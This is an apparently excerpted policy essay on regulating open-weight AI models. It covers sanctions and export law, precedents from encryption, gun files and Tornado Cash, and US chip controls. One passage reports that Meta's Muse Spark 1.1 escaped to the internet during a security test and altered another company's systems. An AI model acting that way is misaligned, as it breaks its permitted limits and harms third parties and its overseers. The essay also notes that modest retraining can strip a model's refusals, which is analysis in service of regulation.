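The exemption for informational materials would probably be a bigger obstacle here than for a chatbot, because weights that anyone may download for free look a lot like a publication. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases.

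MacCarthy argues that a company with a complaint about distillation should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. This may not work for downloaded models, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical articles and not digital files sent electronically. The commission might still be able to act if a model arrived inside a physical product, but most people get models over the internet.

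The administration has done much less than officials discussed in July. Its voluntary safety framework for new models explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce Department's 15 November rule covers remote access to advanced American chips (BIS, 2026) but not American companies that host Chinese models.

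Congress has focused on the government's own use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill of 1 October that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would place the same restrictions on the Pentagon for models from a list of Chinese developers that includes Moonshot. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Zhou expects such rules to make federal contractors cautious about using Chinese models in their other work too.

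These measures, like the earlier bans on DeepSeek, do not depend on how dangerous a model is, so an American lab that published a dangerous model would not lose any federal customers because of them.

### Duties on firms that modify models

Because anyone can alter and rename an open model, the Senate's defence bill also covers "derivative models", whose weights or training data come substantially from a restricted model. These include models made by compressing a restricted model, merging it with another model or training on its answers. Inspectors may be able to recognise a lightly altered copy by comparing its weights with the original's. It would be much harder to prove that a company trained a new model on Kimi K3's answers, because the two models would share no weights.

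In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider how to regulate downstream developers, the companies and people who modify someone else's model. These developers can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues compare regulating them directly, requiring the original developer to guard against risky modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. They favour guidance now and rules for original developers, with narrow duties on downstream developers if necessary. They worry that broad rules would burden a huge number of harmless projects.

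That order of preference makes more sense for a closed model, whose developer can refuse to let customers retrain it, than for Kimi K3. Moonshot can't control retraining after publication, and most regulators can't reach Moonshot, but British regulators can reach a company in Manchester that retrains Kimi K3. For foreign open-weight models, a narrow duty on modifiers may be the only duty a state can enforce.

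The European Union has a rule of this kind, but it is badly suited to the problem. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Eight accelerators that each do 10^15 operations a second would do about 3 × 10^19 in an hour, which is roughly 100,000 times less but could be enough to remove a model's refusals. A regulator could instead require anyone who publishes a capable model with its safeguards removed to test it first, however much computing power the modification used. Download sites could enforce such a rule by taking down versions advertised as lacking safeguards.

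### Acting before the weights are public

All the measures above work better if a government knows about a danger before a developer publishes a model's weights. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it started selling the model through an API. Meta could still change or withdraw the model then, but it planned to publish the next version's weights, which it would not be able to withdraw.

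British and American testers had their results for Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. If the model had proved extremely dangerous, the two governments could have warned the public and perhaps asked Beijing to step in, but neither could have ordered Moonshot to wait. China could have, though its pre-launch checks mostly cover other risks. Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

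The American government has not settled how its framework treats open models before release. MacCarthy understands that the framework's safety reviews exclude open models. Axios describes the framework as a way for labs to cooperate before release, which could include open models. The White House does not plan to publish the text. Chinese labs have little reason to take part either way, because the main incentive is the American government's goodwill.

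A government that can't forbid a foreign lab from publishing a model can still change how much the lab gains by doing so. Under MacCarthy's proposal, Moonshot could lose American hosting income if it published an untested model, and the threat would work best while Moonshot was still deciding whether to publish. Regulators could also require a waiting period between the first sale of a model and the release of its weights. Moonshot chose to wait eleven days. A few more weeks would give testers time to check for biological risks as well as hacking, and would cost the lab little because it could sell access in the meantime.

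A waiting period would also leave regulators more options than a ban. If the tests went badly, the lab could keep the weights private and sell the model only as a monitored service, or retrain it and try again. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might eventually let a developer publish a model without its most dangerous abilities.

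## Earlier attempts to control published code

The US government has tried to control three kinds of code that people shared online: encryption software in the 1990s, files for 3D-printed guns from 2013, and Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments, from 2022. It never took the code out of circulation, though it greatly reduced how many people used Tornado Cash.

### Encryption in the 1990s

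Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the early 1990s the US State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in 1991, and people soon copied it abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable version of the program, as a book. The export rules exempted print, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a later version and rebuilt the working software from them.

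Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department replied that he did, even for instructions in plain English, and Bernstein sued. During the case, President Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting code online as an export if foreigners could download it, and so restricted what an American academic could put on his own website.

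In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials had unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that a rejected applicant could not go to court.

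The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling is therefore not binding, although another appeals court also held in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code.

Strong encryption was easy to get throughout the period of US export controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. The export rules had more effect on companies with mass-market products. Netscape, for example, gave foreign users of its web browser much weaker encryption, which a French student broke in eight days in 1995. Some websites still accepted such weak encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit it against ordinary users.

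### What the law protects today

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was. Later changes removed almost all published encryption from the export rules, which already excluded most other published software. Software generally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on.

Weights that anyone can download would normally qualify for the exclusion of published material from export controls. The Commerce Department's first rule on model weights, in January 2025, covered only the most advanced closed models and expressly left out published ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, there would have been little left for Lutnick's letter of June 2026 to control. An American lab can therefore escape export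 controls by publishing its model, the opposite of what a safety regulator would want. The exclusion matters less for a Chinese lab, since its weights don't start out in the United States.

The Commerce Department could rewrite the exclusion, but it might then face the objections raised in Bernstein's case. It is unclear how well weights would do in court. The Ninth Circuit expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and weights are closer to that than to source code. Snuffle's source code took up fewer than four printed pages, and a trained person could read it. Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them. A lab could answer that researchers study and adapt weights, and that scientists now share such work by publishing them.

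A licensing system could also avoid the faults that the judges found in Bernstein. It could set capability thresholds in advance, give officials a few weeks to decide and let a lab appeal to a court. The judges also recognised an extremely narrow exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government did not invoke it against Snuffle, but it might against a model that tests showed could help make a pathogen.

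Sanctions law has a similar protection, the exemption for "informational materials" that helped TikTok in 2020. Congress created it in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover works in any format. The Treasury interprets it as covering existing works, but not works or services made to order.

On that interpretation, finished weights fit the category of informational materials better than a chatbot's answers, which don't exist until someone asks a question. If the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese lab, Americans might still be able to download its free model lawfully, but they could not pay the lab for API access or technical support. No court has decided whether weights are informational materials.

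### Files for 3D-printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them counted as an unlicensed arms export. Wilson complied, but the files were already on file-sharing sites.

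Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked the courts to let it post the files while the case continued. An appeals court refused in 2016, reasoning that anything posted during the lawsuit would stay online even if the government won, so a temporary order allowing posting would in effect be permanent. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The same reasoning would help a government that asked a judge to delay the release of a model's weights while experts tested it.

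The Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in June 2018, agreeing to let the group post its files for 3D-printed guns and to pay almost $40,000 of its costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July, after the files had been online for a few days. The group's founder, Cody Wilson, then sold the files by post to American customers, because the order concerned online publication. In 2019 the judge ruled that the State Department had not properly explained its change of position.

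In 2020 the government moved control of these files to the Commerce Department, whose rules normally exempt published software. The department made an exception for files that are ready for a machine to make a gun or its main component, so posting one online still requires a licence, even if it is free. States challenged the move, but an appeals court let it stand in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. The Commerce Department could try a similar exception for model weights above some level of capability.

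Gun files are still available despite the rule. In 2020 designers outside the group released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without any regulated parts. Police have seized copies in several countries, and rebels in Myanmar have used it in combat. Wilson's group, which has an address and lawyers, now checks the identity of its customers. The American rule therefore controls the best-known publisher much better than the files.

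### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash lets users hide who paid whom on Ethereum, a ledger of cryptocurrency payments that anyone can read and many independent computers maintain. Users deposit a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and keep a secret code. They later withdraw the same sum to a new address by proving that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Deposits become harder to match with withdrawals as more people use the pool.

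The pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger. In a 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers gave up their power to change the pools. Nobody can now alter or remove them, just as nobody can recall published weights.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash's website, 37 of its smart contracts and an address for donations, which barred Americans from dealing with them. The Treasury said that people, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through the service. A Dutch court later put the total at over $2 billion, and American prosecutors say more than $1 billion.

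Six users of Tornado Cash, including one who had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine, sued the Treasury. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allows the president to block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges held that something is property only if somebody can own it. Nobody owned the unchangeable pools, because nobody could keep anyone else out of them, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money.

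The Fifth Circuit distinguished these pools from smart contracts that their developers can still change or disconnect. Model weights probably fall between the two. Moonshot cannot disconnect a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but it claims ownership through a licence that requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement. A court could more easily treat the model as Moonshot's property than treat the pools as anyone's property. A lab that gave up all its rights to a model would have a stronger case against sanctions on that model.

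In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its blacklist, but it kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on it.

### How much usage fell

Because the ledger is public, researchers could measure the sanctions' effects. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers the first weeks. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a New York Federal Reserve paper by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, covers a longer period on Ethereum. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), by Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, follows three blockchains until June 2025.

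| Study | Fall in use | Money in the pools |
|---|---|---|
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | About 83% in daily deposits | $62.6 million of new deposits by 1 October 2022 |
| Brownworth and colleagues | About 72% in transaction volume | Rose above the earlier level in all but the largest pool |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | More than 90% in weekly transactions within a month | Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value in 18 months |

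The studies agree that usage fell sharply and stayed low. Before the sanctions, Ethereum's pools had more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week, and the combined weekly total later settled in the low hundreds. The studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a well-filled pool still hides payments fairly well. The ledger is public, so the difference presumably comes from the dates and methods used.

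The Treasury's sanctions drove away most users of Tornado Cash but did less to deter those determined to use it. The $62.6 million came from 487 addresses, an average of about $129,000 each. Only 75 of those addresses had deposited before, though some of the others may have belonged to returning users. In March 2024 the analytics company Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers, who were among the sanctions' intended targets, were using the service again.

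Most of the effect came through intermediaries. Cristodaro and colleagues report that digital wallets disabled access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and that companies connecting users to the ledger refused to pass on their requests. Use fell almost as sharply on the two other blockchains, which have weaker ties to the United States, perhaps because the same wallets serve all three.

Companies further from the user cooperated less. Brownworth and colleagues studied builders, the specialised operators that assemble transactions into blocks for the ledger. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions, so builders as a group did not shut the service out. But after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders stopped including these transactions, and two builders then assembled over half of the blocks that contained them.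 Large open-weight models may similarly depend on a few companies, since most users need someone else's computers to run them.

Use of Tornado Cash barely recovered after the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues explain that a shrinking pool gives its remaining users less privacy, which drives more of them away. Downloaded models don't have this weakness, because a copy of Kimi K3 works just as well if everyone else deletes theirs. Sanctions on a model's weights would therefore probably reduce its use by less than the Tornado Cash figures suggest.

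### Prosecuting the developers

The sanctions alone did not cause the drop in use. Dutch police arrested one of Tornado Cash's developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the Treasury acted, so the studies cannot separate the effect of the blacklist from that of the arrest. Similarly, American prosecutors charged two more developers, Semenov and Roman Storm, within a week of the August 2023 ruling that seemed to influence the builders. The continuing prosecutions may also help explain why users stayed away after March 2025.

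The District Court of Oost-Brabant sentenced Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, to five years and four months in prison in May 2024, according to its *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024). He has appealed, and his lawyer discussed the appeal at a 2026 conference, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers.

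Storm lives in Washington State. A New York jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. His retrial on those charges is due to start on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), although the judge has yet to rule on Storm's request for an acquittal.

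The Treasury's action against the code affected use within weeks, but a court overturned it after a little over two years. The cases against the developers have been slower, with mixed results, but they outlasted the sanctions. They also depended on where the developers lived, and Semenov, who was outside both countries' reach, has not stood trial. The pools kept running while Pertsev was in custody.

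Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case relied on more than the published code. *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) describes founders who paid for the service's infrastructure, advertised it and took more than $12 million in profits while knowing that criminals used it. A researcher who posted a model's weights for free and had no further involvement would be harder to convict.

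Developers still fear being prosecuted for what others do with their code. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that upholding Storm's conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. In February 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions.

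### How far weights resemble encryption code

People who expect controls on open-weight models to fail often point to encryption. As with the encryption program PGP, anyone can copy published weights and no government can recall them. The politics are also similar, since many large companies opposed the encryption rules in the 1990s and many now support open weights.

Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised tools, citing a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools. The survey shows that some people break bans, but not how many obey them. Most Tornado Cash users stopped using it even though the code still worked.

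The main weakness of the encryption comparison is that encryption was easy to recreate. A competent programmer anywhere could build a strong program from a published method, so foreign versions would have existed whatever Washington did. But very few organisations can train a frontier model. Gomes reports that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%. If those two governments stopped their labs from publishing a dangerous model, few others could soon produce a substitute. Neither government could achieve this alone, as American officials found with Kimi K3.

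Running costs also affect how much control a state has. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so Washington had no cloud companies to act through, whereas a state can use them to control Kimi K3. This advantage shrinks as running costs fall. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Models small enough to run on a laptop are already quite similar to PGP in this respect.

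Models also go out of date much faster than encryption methods. Good encryption from the 1990s could stay useful for decades, but most companies want the latest model. A state therefore gets a new chance to bargain with the developer at each release, while the US government had only one chance with PGP.

Someone who wants to cause harm may not need the latest model. If a model can help make a pathogen today, it could still do so in ten years, on cheaper hardware. Hacking is somewhat different because software companies can fix the flaws a model finds, so even a few months' delay could be valuable. A delay would help against biological weapons only if governments used the time to improve defences such as vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

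## Chips and rented computing power

Unlike PGP, a frontier model depends on thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government with power over those companies can hold back a lab in a country where it cannot fine, arrest or inspect anyone. The United States has used this power far more than any other country, mainly to keep computing power from China's military and from Chinese AI companies.

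### Why chip rules reach foreign labs

Nvidia designs most of the chips that labs use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips. TSMC buys its most important machines from a handful of suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make almost all the fast memory that AI chips need.

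American export law covers much of this chain through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under US law if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes for a buyer in Malaysia can need an American licence even if it never passes through the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, applied it to AI chips in 2022 and widened it in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

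American officials still can't raid a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent, but the rule works because a chipmaker that ignored it could lose its American tools, software and customers. Few other governments have similar leverage. Brazil or Kenya, for example, could not keep chips from Moonshot. The Netherlands and Japan make essential machines and have restricted some sales to China, and a US Senate bill would compel them to match American limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

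### How a chip control works

Suppose a company wants to ship Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, to a data centre abroad. It first has to know how powerful the chip is. American rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800. Some chips below that level also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area. This makes it harder to get round the limit by using many small chips.

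The exporter then looks at where the chips are going and who is buying them. The strictest treatment applies to Macau and to about twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Since November 2023, selling the chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places has required a licence wherever the buyer is located, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by moving the purchase abroad.

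If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application. It applies a presumption of denial to some sales and decides others case by case. A licence may limit who can use the chips and for what.

Once chips are delivered, enforcement depends largely on the buyer keeping its promises. Exporters have to check their customers, and American officials can visit a site if the host country lets them in. In 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

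### From the first controls to the current sales policy

The United States introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the H800, which was about as powerful as the H100 but had slower connections. The 2023 update dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below another limit of 2,400. The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again in July.

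The most ambitious chip controls were in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. Most other countries would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A country could have doubled its quota by making an agreement with the US government.

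The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a new foreign direct product rule for certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A large closed model that a foreign lab trained in India, for example, could have come under American export law because of the chips the lab used. But the government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

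In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China. According to the Compute Law Blog, the change applies to direct exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the newer B300 does not.

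Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, an exporter that wants one of these licences may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States for use there. The sales must not reduce supply to American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent American laboratory must also confirm each chip's technical capabilities. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must give BIS lists of remote users from China and certain other countries and verify limits on transfers of model weights.

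### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese lab could not buy restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the lab. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this arrangement.

The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the seller knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

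If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule controls chips, and whether a chip needs a licence depends on who the customer is. BIS can therefore avoid the question of whether logging in to a foreign server is an export, which was the weak point in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

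"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The table compares this limit with the 32 H100s on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 and the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024.

| Use | Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
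| One running copy of Kimi K3 | 32 | 0.5 million | 4% |
| The limit | about 760 | 12 million | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3's training cluster | 2,048 | 32 million | 270% |

A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power at one site to run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3 without triggering the rule. It could also train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run, which would take 760 chips about five months if they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's larger cluster. Today's leading models need far more computing power to train than V3 did, so the rule should affect frontier training much more than everyday use.

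Linking several smaller sites would not get round the limit, because the rule counts facilities together if they share resources and balance workloads as one system. Unconnected data centres count separately, and a company can easily divide the work of answering customers between them, but not a large training run. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training into China and run finished models overseas, which would fit this limit.

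The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

The rule also concerns Chinese chip designers that use foreign factories. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a chip it had made for the Chinese company Sophgo matched part of a Huawei AI processor. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise if the designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

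Several questions remain open:

- The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A data centre may struggle to tell whether a customer is training a recommender or a chatbot, since both can use similar models.
- It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could deal with that, depending on which version Congress passes.
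- A lab could move its headquarters and parent company to a neutral country. Sellers must still look for Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement itself turns on headquarters.
- Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals contestable, so operators may dispute whether past rentals were lawful.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the rule afterwards. It also hasn't said how often it will grant licences. If it grants them freely, many existing rentals could continue.

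### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of how many restricted chips Chinese companies have obtained vary widely, partly because smugglers hide their activity. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

SemiAnalysis now says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips. Smuggling did not necessarily grow sevenfold between the two estimates, because the newer one covers several years instead of one and may include chips that companies bought legally.

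The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American authorities suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China. CyberScoop cites reports that Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Alice Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of those ties.

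The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over. In mid-November 2026 the two departments were still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

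The November rule came out during this dispute, and BIS's announcement emphasized that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A president who wants a trade deal can weaken a chip control, much as one who wanted a sale of TikTok weakened the ban on it.

Renting was probably easier for Chinese labs than smuggling, because much of it was lawful or in a grey area. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for an H100, that would rent about 700,000 chips for a year. Large customers usually pay less, so the amount of computing power could be greater. The delays and cancellations suggest that cloud companies took the rule seriously within weeks, though some of the business may return if BIS grants licences.

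### Whether the controls slow Chinese labs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. In November 2026 Reuters reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. Labs with plenty of chips also run late, so a delay alone is weak evidence that the chip ban is slowing a lab. DeepSeek's delay is stronger evidence because the reported cause was the substitute chips.

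Chinese labs have kept producing strong models such as Kimi K3. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about four-fifths as many calculations per second as an H100, and Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Image models are much smaller than frontier language models, so this shows Huawei's chips can handle training, but not that they can replace Nvidia's at the largest scale.

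Strong Chinese models don't prove that chips matter less than Washington thought, because they may partly reflect leaks in the export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit the first version of the controls. If SemiAnalysis is right, hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have also reached the country. Nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips, so the size of any delay is a guess.

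The controls only delay a lab from reaching a particular ability, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level. A lab that can't train a dangerous model this year may be able to do so later with the chips it already has. The controls have a longer-lasting effect on how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve.

### Slower labs are not necessarily safer labs

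A delay can still help, most clearly against hacking, because it gives software companies time to fix flaws. It would also give governments more time to develop tests. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, the number of chips a lab has could determine how fast its models improve. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, as central to the American debate. They compare making deals with China to strict enforcement and think a path between the two is more likely.

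But a shortage of chips does not make a lab more careful, and could make it less so. A lab with little computing power may use less of it for safety tests, or copy abilities from American models through distillation. A lab that can't get enough chips to serve foreign customers has an extra reason to publish its weights and let other companies run them. Training in China would also move the work out of foreign data centres, where operators at least have to know who their customers are.

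The more basic problem is that these rules contain no safety condition. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the risk that hostile countries will use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, spying and disinformation. Some of these are also AI safety concerns, but whether the rule applies depends on where a company is headquartered. A Chinese lab that let foreign experts test every model would face the same restrictions as one that refused, and an American lab can buy chips regardless of its safety practices.

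The earlier formula for when a developer obeys a safety rule makes this clearer. Chips add another term:

C < p × F + q × V + r × K

K is how much more American chips are worth to the lab than what it could get from other suppliers, and r is the chance that it would lose them for breaking the safety rule. For a Chinese lab today, r is zero because no rule makes its access to chips depend on safety.

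A safety condition could change the result. In the earlier example, the open-weight lab's expected cost of refusing the tests was only $7 million, while running them cost $30 million. If American chips were worth $100 million to the lab and refusing carried a 40% chance of losing them, the expected cost of refusing would rise to $47 million and the lab would run the tests. These figures are also invented, but they show why chips could matter for a lab that earns little from sales and has no assets abroad to seize.

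### How to add a safety condition

American export licences already carry detailed conditions, so officials would not have to invent a new system. The January 2026 policy requires an independent laboratory to test every chip, though only for performance. In earlier rules for trusted data centres, BIS asked operators to meet security standards, have a credible plan to respect human rights and have no ties to military users. The diffusion rule, which never took effect, would have offered better access to chips in return for security measures, an arrangement close to what a safety regulator would need.

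BIS could, for example, let a Malaysian data centre rent chips to Moonshot on condition that Moonshot gave government testers its models a month before publishing the weights. This would work better with rented chips than with sold ones, because a data centre can end a rental the same day the lab breaks its promise, while a buyer would keep the chips. The lab would also have to keep its promise for as long as it needed the computing power, which would give the US government repeated chances to bargain.

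The condition would influence Moonshot only if the company believed that good behaviour would earn it chips. American officials have spent four years trying to limit Chinese computing power, and many would object to a powerful Chinese model even if it passed every test. Moonshot might reasonably expect to lose the chips in the next trade dispute, however it behaved. China might also forbid its labs to show their models to American testers. The condition would probably be easier to introduce in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where Washington has less reason to want labs to fail and now controls the supply of chips.

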